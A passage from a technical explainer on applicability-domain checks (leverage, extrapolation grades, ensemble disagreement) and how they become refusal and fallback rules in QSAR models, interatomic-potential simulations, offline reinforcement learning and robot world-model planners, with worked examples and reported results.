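The quantity $h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$ is the leverage. If the chemist now measures the new chemical, that measurement has noise of its own, independent of the rest, so the two variances add up:

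$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{\text{new}} - \hat y) = \sigma^2(1 + h).$$

At $h = 0.1$ the typical error is 5% larger than the noise, and at $h = 3$ it is twice the noise. The leverage $h$ does not depend on the measured values, so it is the same for every property the chemist models with these descriptors. If the model has an intercept, $h = 1/n + d^2/(n-1)$, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the centroid.

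### The warning value and two small examples

The leverages of the training chemicals always add up to the number of coefficients, $p + 1$, so their average is $(p+1)/n$. By convention, a chemical is outside the domain if its leverage exceeds three times that average:

$$h^* = \frac{3(p+1)}{n}.$$

With a single descriptor, the leverage simplifies to

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

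If the training points are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their mean is 3, their squared deviations from it sum to 10, and the threshold is $h^* = 3 \times 2/5 = 1.2$. A query at 6 has $h = 0.2 + 9/10 = 1.1$ and passes, although it lies outside the range of the training data. A query at 7 has $h = 0.2 + 16/10 = 1.8$ and fails.

Taking ten measurements at each of the five points instead of one would divide every leverage and the warning value by ten, so the same chemicals would exceed the warning value. But the typical error at $h^*$ would fall from 1.48 times the noise to 1.06 times. The warning value therefore limits how unusual a chemical can be compared with the training set, which is not the same as the stated reliability in the OECD's definition. Someone who trusts the linear model could instead choose a tolerable error and work out the limit on $h$ from the prediction error variance, $\sigma^2(1+h)$.

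With training points at 1, 2, 8 and 9, the mean is 5, so a query at 5 has $h = 0.25$, the lowest possible value, even though it sits in an empty gap. This is correct if the true relationship is a straight line, because data at both ends fix the middle of a line best. If the true relationship is instead the curve $y = (x-5)^2$, the fitted line is level at 12.5 and is off by 3.5 at each training point and by 12.5 at the query.

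### The Williams plot and current use in chemistry

Chemists often show leverage in a Williams plot, which has one dot per chemical. The horizontal axis is leverage, with a vertical line at $h^*$. The vertical axis is the standardised residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values divided by its expected spread, usually with horizontal lines at plus and minus 3. A dot to the right of $h^*$ but between the horizontal lines is an unusual chemical that the model still fits, though it may have pulled the model towards itself. A dot to the left of $h^*$ but outside the horizontal lines is an ordinary-looking chemical with a bad prediction, perhaps because of a faulty measurement or a different mechanism of toxicity.

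A new chemical has no measured value, so a chemist can calculate its leverage but not the model's prediction error. Likewise, a planner can't calculate the prediction error for a plan it hasn't yet acted on.

In *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, Alker, Tsiros and colleagues (2026) applied leverage to a linear model, the kind it was made for. They fitted the model to 34 PFAS, a class of very persistent industrial chemicals, to predict how strongly each activates a receptor involved in fat metabolism. A chemical had to pass both the leverage check and a bounding box. The box makes up for one weakness of leverage, since it would exclude the query at 6, but neither check can detect the gap at 5. Of more than 10,000 PFAS, about 10% passed both checks.

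Others use leverage with models that are far from linear. *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* (Elsayad and Elsayad, 2026) combines it with a similarity check and a nearest-neighbour distance for stacked ensembles, which blend the predictions of several kinds of model. The variance formula does not hold for these ensembles, so leverage only measures distance from the centre of the data.

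### Pessimism in linear decision problems

Leverage also matters when a planner compares actions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers an agent that must choose a policy using only a fixed set of recordings. In the paper's simplest case, the agent has several actions with unknown average rewards, and the noise has variance 1. If action $a$ appears $N(a)$ times in the recordings, its sample average has variance $1/N(a)$. An agent that takes the action with the highest sample average is subject to the selection effect that misleads planners, and will often choose an action that was recorded only once because that one result happened to be good.

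The variance $1/N(a)$ is a leverage. If each action is a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, $X^{\top}X$ is a diagonal matrix of trial counts, and the leverage is $h = 1/N(a)$. The remedy is to subtract a multiple of $\sqrt h$ from each action's estimated reward. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.6 over 100 trials and another has a reward of 1.2 in a single trial. After subtracting $\sqrt h$, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.2, so the agent chooses the well-tested action.

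Jin and colleagues extend this to problems with many steps, on the condition that the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ entries. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the value of every state and action by regression and subtracts the penalty

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{i}\phi_i\phi_i^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

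where the sum runs over the recorded transitions for that step. It then selects the action with the highest remaining value. Apart from the small term $\lambda I$, which keeps the matrix invertible, the expression under the root is the leverage of $\phi(s,a)$.

They prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Gaps in the data elsewhere do not weaken this guarantee, so recordings that cover the right way to pull out a block need not include sideways yanks. The proof works because $\Gamma$ bounds the error at every state and action at once, so the agent cannot find an exception by searching.

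That protection requires a large $\beta$, which in the theorem grows with the number of features and the number of steps. With 100 features and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the penalty is smaller than the largest possible total reward only where the leverage is below 1/10,000. Someone who wants a usable policy from limited data will probably choose a much smaller $\beta$, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

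If the agent can still experiment, it can add the same quantity as a bonus instead of subtracting it, which leads it to try what the data don't cover. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the two uses.

### Bayesian last layers

Many neural networks end in a linear layer, so their output is linear in the last hidden layer's features, $\phi(x)$. A Bayesian last layer treats everything before that point as fixed and puts a normal distribution on the final weights. The variance of a new observation about its prediction is then

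$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)\right),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the training cases. This is the regression formula again, with learned features in place of descriptors. It is cheap, because an engineer can compute the matrix after training with one pass through the data. A world model that predicts thousands of latent coordinates from the same last layer needs only one such matrix for all of them.

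Developers of learned force models already use this approach. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) reports that the general-purpose model PET-MAD comes with a last-layer estimate, which its developers calibrate against observed energy errors.

### A refusal rule for molecular simulations

Molecular dynamics simulates a material by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and repeating. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are so slow that they usually limit a simulation to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds. A learned force model predicts the forces quickly instead. It is not a full world model because it has no action input, but a simulation that runs on it is much like a rollout.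 The simulated atoms tend to move into states where the model wrongly predicts low energy, much as a planner tends to choose plans for which its model wrongly predicts low cost.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, proposed a check for such simulations. Their model predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms $x$ as a weighted sum of $m$ fixed functions, $E(x) = \sum_j \theta_j b_j(x)$, and the forces follow from the energy. From the training data, an algorithm called maxvol selects $m$ arrangements, the active set, whose rows $b(x)$ form a square matrix $A$. It looks for the selection with the largest absolute determinant, which makes the arrangements as different from one another as possible. For a new arrangement $x^*$, the extrapolation grade $\gamma$ is

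$$\gamma(x^*) = \max_k |c_k|, \qquad (c_1, \dots, c_m) = b(x^*)^{\top}A^{-1}.$$

The predicted energy of $x^*$ is a linear combination of the energies of the active set, $E(x^*) = \sum_k c_k E(x_k)$. If no $|c_k|$ exceeds 1, the model is interpolating by this definition. Replacing member $k$ with $x^*$ would multiply the size of the determinant by $|c_k|$.

The link with leverage is close. Computed on the active set alone, the leverage of $x^*$ is $\sum_k c_k^2$, so leverage adds up the squares of the same numbers of which the grade takes the largest. For a straight line, the active set is just the two outermost training points, and the earlier examples come out as follows:

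| Training points | Query | Leverage $h$ | Warning value $h^*$ | Extrapolation grade $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 8, 9 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The grade does not detect the gap either. A threshold of 1 would exclude everything beyond the outermost points, but users normally set the threshold at 2 or more, which in the first example would accept queries up to 9.

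The simulation applies the check at every time step:

1. Compute $\gamma$ for the current arrangement.
2. If $\gamma$ is at or below the threshold, use the model's forces and continue.
3. Otherwise pause and calculate the energy and forces quantum-mechanically.
4. Add the result to the training data, update the active set and refit the model.
5. Continue with the forces from the refitted model.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested this on 128 lithium atoms with a model of 100 parameters. The number of exact calculations fell steeply as they raised the threshold, while the typical force error hardly changed:

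| Threshold | Exact calculations | Typical force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

Most of the interruptions came in the first few picoseconds. The grade $\gamma$ was also a rough guide to the error, since for 95% of the arrangements the force error in eV/Å was between 0.04 and 0.22 times $\gamma$.

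A longer test at lithium's melting point shows the benefit more clearly. With fixed training data, the model sent the simulation into an impossible state, with atoms almost on top of each other, about every 15 picoseconds. Adding an exact calculation every 100 steps extended the interval to 150 picoseconds but required 1,500 calculations. When the grade triggered the calculations instead, the simulation ran for half a microsecond without a failure and needed about 50 additional calculations, or one every 10 nanoseconds on average.

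The rule also worked when the regime changed. The researchers took a model trained on crystalline lithium at 450 kelvin and restarted the simulation at 900 kelvin. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the new calculations came in the next 100. Adding data on the liquid reduced the force error there from about 12 eV/Å to 0.06. The error on the crystal rose from 0.016 to 0.030 at 300 kelvin, because the same 100 parameters now had to fit both phases.

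### Two thresholds, and use in 2025 and 2026

Refitting the model in the middle of a run changes the forces abruptly, so energy is no longer conserved. *The MLIP package* (Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two thresholds. Above the lower one, typically about 2, the software saves the arrangement for a later exact calculation but lets the simulation continue. Above the upper one, about 10, it stops the simulation. The user then runs the exact calculation on a selection of the saved arrangements, retrains the model and restarts the simulation from the beginning.

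In their example with 108 aluminium atoms, the initial model had 10 training arrangements. The first attempt lasted one time step and the second lasted four. The 58th completed all 10,000 steps without encountering anything new, after 225 additions to the training data. Over the same period, the average force error on separate test data fell only from 13.5% to 12%, so a developer who looked at average accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement in how much of the run the model could complete.

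The scheme is still in everyday use with nearly the same thresholds. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets them at 2.1 and 10 for potassium and sodium–potassium alloys. *AutoPot* (2026), which automates the whole loop, classifies extrapolation as accurate for grades up to 2, still reliable for grades up to 10, and risky above 10. A 2026 study of table salt, *Long-range machine-learning potentials with environment-dependent charges enable predicting LO-TO splitting*, also stops the simulation when the grade exceeds an upper threshold.

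Meng and colleagues also compared a single grade for the whole arrangement with a separate grade for each atom's surroundings. The separate grades are more sensitive, since often only a few atoms are in a new situation. They regularly led to exact calculations on 16-atom and 54-atom arrangements, whereas the single grade led to only one on a 16-atom arrangement and none on a 54-atom one. Exact calculations accounted for about 95% of the computation in training, so using separate grades required much more computation.

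The active set is sensitive to outliers because it consists of extremes. In the example with points from 1 to 5, one stray training point at 41 would make everything up to 41 count as interpolation. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes software that, for a similar reason, discards atoms with extreme forces before building the active set. Size can also be a problem. In *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026), one set of tools ran out of memory on more than 100,000 structures with 16 elements.

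In *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) reviewed more than seventy studies that use this grade or its rivals to select training data. They report that active selection greatly reduces the number of exact calculations, often tenfold, but that no measure of uncertainty works best everywhere. In at least one case, random selection produced a better model than active selection.

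When the grade triggers a refusal, the atomic simulation pauses while the exact calculation runs, and the result also makes the next refusal less likely. This fallback is as good as the chemist's laboratory test, and a robot arm has no equivalent.

### When the features are learned

The formula $\sigma^2(1+h)$ assumes that the outcome is linear in the features, even outside the data. Podryabinkin and Shapeev could defend this assumption because they chose their functions in advance, based on the physics of how atoms interact. For models that are not linear in their parameters, *Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) uses a linear approximation around the fitted parameters, with the derivatives $\partial E/\partial\theta_j$ as features. This approximation is reasonable as long as new data would change the parameters only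 slightly, which is least likely for the unfamiliar arrangements the check is meant to catch.

A neural network learns its features from the training data. Training keeps the distinctions that helped with those data and may discard others that matter elsewhere. Lysogorskiy and colleagues found an example in GRACE, a family of neural force models that cover much of the periodic table. The last hidden layer has 65 features, but the network computes them all from 17 numbers. With only seven neighbours, an atom's surroundings can vary in 18 independent ways. Physically different surroundings can therefore have identical features and identical leverage, so no leverage threshold can separate them.

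They then measured how well various checks ranked atoms by force error, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The extrapolation grade on the last hidden layer reached only 0.08 on new structures from the same collection as the training data and 0.38 on a different collection. The last-layer estimate of the kind used in PET-MAD did worse. Disagreement among three separately trained models reached 0.72 and 0.85 but took three times as much computation.

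Lysogorskiy and colleagues raised the first figure from 0.08 to 0.18 by computing the grade from different features, 7,194 numbers taken from earlier in the network and compressed to 131. Using a separate active set for each cluster of training data raised it to 0.28, and replacing the grade with the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster raised it to 0.38. Clustering also helps detect gaps in the training data. In the example with points at 1, 2, 8 and 9, the cluster centres would be 1.5 and 8.5, and the query at 5 would be far from both.

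Ranking errors well did not guarantee a sensible domain. One set of features ranked errors slightly better than the set finally chosen, but failed when the atoms of a crystal were pulled apart. As neighbouring atoms moved out of range, the features shrank towards zero. Zero lay within the broad spread of the training data, so the check accepted the stretched crystals for all six elements tested.

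The version they chose adds at most about 6% to the computation a simulation needs. For a large GRACE model on an unfamiliar collection, it flagged 29% of the atoms, whose average force error was 8.4 eV/Å, compared with 0.12 eV/Å for the rest. On a benchmark of crystals close to the training data, it excluded a fifth of the structures but lowered the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom.

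## Turning a domain check into a refusal rule for a planner

An engineer who attaches a domain check to a planner has more to decide than a chemist does. The engineer must choose which of a plan's many states and actions to check, and what the robot should do when a plan fails the check.

### What to check

Checking the present observation takes the least computation. Once per time step, the system encodes the current camera image and measures how far the encoding lies from the training data. This is the only check on a real state instead of a predicted one, and it can catch a tower of an unfamiliar shape or a dirty lens. But it gives the same result whether the planner is about to pull a block slowly or yank it sideways, so it can't help the planner choose between them.

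Checking each imagined state in a rollout distinguishes between plans, but it can miss a wrong prediction that looks ordinary, such as the simulated car's jump to a safe spot.

The check can instead cover each state together with the planner's proposed action. This is the closest match to what a chemist checks, because the state and action are the predictor's inputs. A sideways yank from an upright stack fails the check even if the model predicts that the stack will stay upright. It also helps that the imagined state is usually still about right at the first unsupported step of a rollout, because all the earlier steps had support.

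Finally, the engineer can combine the step scores into one score for the whole plan. An average can mask one terrible step among many good ones, while a maximum is more likely to wrongly reject long plans. If a check wrongly flags 5% of familiar steps, independently of each other, then it flags at least one step in 23% of familiar five-step plans and 79% of familiar thirty-step plans.

### What a refusal does

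When a step fails the check, the planner can discard the whole plan, cut the rollout short at that step, or subtract a penalty from the plan's score. These choices can lead to different actions. Suppose the planner compares three four-step plans by total predicted reward, and the check flags any step with an uncertainty above 0.5:

| Plan | Predicted reward per step | Uncertainty per step |
|---|---|---|
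| Slow pull | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Tilted pull | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Sideways yank | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

| Rule | Slow pull | Tilted pull | Sideways yank | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4 | 8 | 12 | yank |
| Discard any plan with a flagged step | 4 | – | – | slow pull |
| Cut short after the first flagged step | 4 | 4 | 6 | yank |
| Cut short, then −10 for each remaining step | 4 | −16 | −14 | slow pull |
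| Subtract 1 × uncertainty | 3.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 | yank |
| Subtract 4 × uncertainty | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 | tilted pull |

Cutting a rollout short deters a planner from leaving the data only if the plan loses enough reward as a result. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending early would raise the plan's score. A penalty allows a brief excursion outside the data if the reward is large enough, but the choice of plan then depends heavily on the penalty's weight.

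A penalty also never makes the planner refuse. If every candidate is badly supported, the planner still picks the one with the best score instead of switching to a fallback.

### A complete rule

The following rule checks each state-action pair, discards plans that fail the check, and has two levels of fallback. $D$ is any score that is high where support is low.

```
Given: encoder E, predictor P, score D, threshold ε,
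       fallback policy F, plan length T

At every time step:
    s ← E(current observation)
    best ← none

    For each candidate plan (a_1, ..., a_T):
        z ← s
        supported ← true
        For t = 1 to T:
            If D(z, a_t) > ε:
                supported ← false
                leave the inner loop
            z ← P(z, a_t)
        If supported, and the predicted cost of z is below that of best:
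            best ← (a_1, ..., a_T)

    If best is not none:
        carry out the first action of best
    Else if D(s, F(s)) ≤ ε:
        carry out F(s)
    Else:
        stop and ask a person
```

The last branch follows a rule from Seo and colleagues, who stop the robot when even the fallback's action is too uncertain. Without that branch, a robot in an unfamiliar situation would follow a fallback policy that has as little support there as the planner. The rule assumes that stopping is safe.

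### MOReL and MOPO

Two groups published influential versions of such rules in May 2020 for learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings. Both versions apply the check during training, when the policy acts inside the learned model.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all pairs of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known if one can guarantee that the model's distribution over next states is within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. They then change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT:

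$$\hat P_{\text{pess}}(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT}, \\ \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under the fourth rule in the table above, the agent cannot leave HALT and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at each step there. A policy trained in this pessimistic model learns to stay where the model is accurate.

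The construction limits how much a policy can gain from the model's errors. If the starting states are known and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then for every policy $\pi$

$$J_{\text{pess}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{world}}(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step it lies in the future. The last term grows quickly for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, returns lie between −100 and 100, and the term is $19{,}800\,\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 allows an overestimate of about 20. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows 198, nearly the whole range, so the bound is then almost worthless.

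We usually can't guarantee $\alpha$ for a neural network, so in practice Kidambi and colleagues train four models and call a pair unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. They tested this on simulated walking robots with 20 sets of recordings, each a million time steps long, and got the best average result on 12 of them. A version without the check also did well at first, but its real performance often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, while the version with the check kept improving almost steadily.

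Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty instead:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

If $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error at every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return. The trained policy's true return then falls short of any other policy's by at most $2\lambda$ times the total $u$ that the other policy accumulates in the model. This guarantee has the same form as Jin and colleagues' bound for linear problems and is similarly strict. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of up to 1, the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99, so an error bound of about 0.01 cancels the largest possible reward.

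The practical version of this method also lacks the guarantee. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ and set $u$ to the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts, which is closer to a measure of noise than of missing data. MOPO-style methods now typically use disagreement between models, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still presents the two methods as the basic pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies such a penalty to policies for real robots.

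Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the episode. One of their tests requires the policy to leave familiar states and return. They had recordings of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded the policy for jumping while it ran. The best recorded run scored 1,809 by the new reward, a policy trained without the penalty averaged 2,971, and one trained with it averaged 4,017. But on one data set for a one-legged hopper, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

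On twelve shared data sets, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO averaged 37. MOReL did better on all eight data sets for the hopper and a two-legged walker, while MOPO did better on all four for the cheetah. The methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy, so these results don't show whether halting works better than a penalty.

The third rule in the table, which cuts rollouts short and adds nothing, is also in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the rule amounts to planning with a zero-reward HALT state.

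None of these methods lets the finished policy refuse to act, because HALT and the penalty exist only in the model used for training. The policy has learned to avoid unfamiliar states, but if a shove or an odd starting position puts the robot in one, the policy still produces an action.

### Planning inside a trusted region

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, check plans before the robot carries them out, and they calculate the size of the domain from the model's measured errors. Let $f(x,u)$ be the true next state after control $u$ in state $x$, and $g(x,u)$ the model's prediction. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast a function can change. Applied to the error $f - g$, it means that moving a distance $d$ changes the error by at most $L\,d$. For a new pair $(x,u)$ and a training pair $(\bar x, \bar u)$, it follows that

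$$\lVert f(x,u) - g(x,u) \rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert (x,u) - (\bar x, \bar u) \rVert + \lVert f(\bar x, \bar u) - g(\bar x, \bar u) \rVert.$$

The error at a new point is at most the error at a training point plus $L$ times the distance between them. For a whole region $D$ this gives a single bound,

$$\varepsilon = L\,b + e,$$

where $b$ is the largest distance from any point in $D$ to its nearest training point and $e$ is the largest training error. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, a straight line approximates a curve, with $L = 0.192$, $b = 0.363$ and $e = 0.116$. The line is therefore nowhere more than 0.186 from the curve within the region.

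The trusted region consists of all points within a radius $r$ of some training pair, leaving out training pairs with unusually large errors. A plan also has to keep clear of the edge, because the real system may end up as far as $\varepsilon$ from the predicted state. If every pair of state and control in the plan lies within $r - \varepsilon$ of a training pair, the error cannot carry the system outside. This works only if $L$ is below 1 and

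$$r > \frac{e}{1 - L},$$

since otherwise $\varepsilon$ could use up the whole radius. With $L = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$, for instance, $r$ must exceed 0.125. A radius of 0.5 gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.2, and the planner can use anything within 0.3 of a training pair.

This is a nearest-neighbour check whose threshold is derived from a stated error, so it is one of the few planning rules that fit the OECD's definition of an applicability domain. The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the start and drops every extension that fails the check. The paper's pseudocode has no exit condition for when no trusted path to the goal exists, so a user has to add a time limit and a fallback.

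Bounding the error at each step doesn't bound the error over a whole path, because small errors could add up. Knuth and colleagues therefore also require every step to have a control that, according to the model, returns the system to the plan in one move. The deviation from the plan then stays below $\varepsilon$ however long the plan is.

The researchers tested this on an artificial two-dimensional system with 9,000 training points. The largest deviation in 70 trials was 0.199, within the bound of 0.215, while a planner that skipped the checks deviated by 8.7 on average. In this system, checking the domain reduced deviation only when combined with course correction. When the researchers executed the trusted plans without correction, the average deviation was 12.8, compared with 10.4 for the unchecked planner under the same conditions.

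On a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and 9 million training points, the bound was 0.134 and the largest deviation was about 0.01. The quadrotor never collided in 500 runs among obstacles. Planning took 100 seconds with the checks and 15 minutes without them, because searching near the data was faster. On a simulated arm with seven joints, the largest deviation was 0.038 with the checks and 1.265 without them.

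The guarantee depends on $L$, which is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by sampling batches of point pairs, recording the steepest slope in each batch, and fitting a distribution to these maxima. They then choose a value that should be high enough with 97.5% probability. The method needs three such constants, so the probability that all three are high enough is about 93%, and this figure is exact only for infinitely large batches.

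The assumptions exclude most robots that plan from camera images. The world must be free of noise, because two identical inputs with different outcomes would make the slope infinite. The robot needs at least as many controls as state variables, but an arm with seven commands may have a latent state of more than a thousand numbers. Contact is also a problem because it can make the true dynamics extremely steep. If a millimetre's difference in position determines whether a tower stands or falls, $L$ will be far above 1 unless the model reproduces that steepness.

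### A novelty penalty for DINO-WM

*DINO-WM* (2024) introduced a world model that encodes images with DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of pictures, and learns only the predictor from the robot's own data. Its planner uses the cross-entropy method.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a penalty for unfamiliar predicted states. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the latent states of the training images. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error $R$ can serve as a novelty score. The planner minimises

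$$\hat c = \lVert \hat z_T - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 + w \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\hat z_t),$$

where the squared distance is an average over the coordinates and $w$ is a weight.

The tests had a simulated arm push small particles into a shape, push a rope, and pick up and place a cloth. Jing and Boularias deliberately used little training data, for example 100 recordings of 20 images for the particles. They measured the remaining distance between the final and the desired arrangement, so lower is better:

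| Task | No penalty | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The paper's headline results use the best weight for each task, which reduces the distance by 7%, 27% and 42%. A single weight of 0.25 would also have reduced it on all three tasks, by 18% for the rope. But each number is an average over only five scenes. The jump from 5.4 to 8.2 and back to 6.1 for the cloth suggests that chance has a large effect, and the smallest weight gave a worse result on the particle task than no penalty.

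The design has two of the weaknesses described above. It scores only the predicted states, so it can't detect an unfamiliar action that the model predicts will end in a familiar state. Tian and colleagues, who also worked with DINO-WM, found that scores computed from predicted states were little better than chance at telling failing plans from working ones. The rule also has no threshold or fallback, so it always returns a plan.

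### UNISafe

UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, has all the parts of a refusal rule: an uncertainty score, a calibrated threshold, an analysis of which states lead to trouble and a learned fallback. It can supervise any source of actions, including a person with a remote control.

It builds on a filter by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their example is a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the bottom. Once it has yanked the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although none has fallen yet. A filter that reacts only to visible spills would be too late. Reachability analysis looks for these doomed states. A classifier gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure,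 and a value function $V$ extends it into the future:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}, \qquad z' = P(z,a).$$

$V(z)$ is the worst margin that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If $V(z)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. The fallback is the action that maximises $V(z')$. Latent states are too large to compute $V$ exactly, so both groups approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

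This gives the selection effect a new opportunity. The fallback is the action with the best predicted safety, which may be one whose danger the model underestimates. Seo and colleagues therefore treat leaving the data as another kind of failure. They replace the margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty of the transition that led to $z$, $\varepsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. $V$ is then also negative in states from which the robot can no longer avoid leaving the data, so the filter can intervene before it reaches the edge. And the fallback has to stay within the data itself.

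The uncertainty $u$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arm. These networks are separate from the world model because training several copies of the whole model would take a lot of computation and, in the researchers' experience, gave worse results. The threshold is set from held-out recordings. For the car and the simulated blocks, it ensures that a new recording of the familiar kind has at most a 5% chance of having more than 5% of its steps above the threshold. At run time, the filter predicts the next state for the proposed action. If $V$ in that state is above a small margin, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback's action.

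The first test used a simulated car and 1,000 safe recordings that never entered the forbidden area, so the filter had to infer the danger from the lack of data. The researchers knew the true dynamics and could calculate exactly which states were safe:

| Uncertainty score | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state | 99% | 56% | 64% |
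| Density of state and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Variance of the ensemble's predictions | 89% | 97% | 94% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 93% | 95% | 97% |

Including the action in the density check made it much better, because the model tends to predict familiar states even after unfamiliar actions. The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of score. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the disagreement score identified only 43% of the unsafe states.

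In a second car test, the recordings included a few collisions with an obstacle in the middle. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car heading for the obstacle, the filter kept it safe in 82% of drives, compared with 63% for a version that only considered known failures. Over all starting positions from which safety was possible, the filter scored 97% and the other version 98%, so the gain was confined to the hard cases. The researchers also helped the filter by using the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty beyond the edge of the map, where the area was safe but unfamiliar. A robot with only a camera would not know its true position.

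In the block-plucking task, the filter supervised a trained policy from 1,000 random starting conditions. A run times out if the robot neither succeeds nor fails:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Known failures and density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
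| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

The full system halved the failures, but about half of that improvement came from the classifier of known failures, without any domain check. Adding disagreement turned another tenth of the runs from failures into successes or timeouts. Its failure rate was four points lower than with density, a difference of only about two standard errors. The variance score had the fewest failures, but more than a quarter of its runs timed out, probably because the score also reacts to noise.

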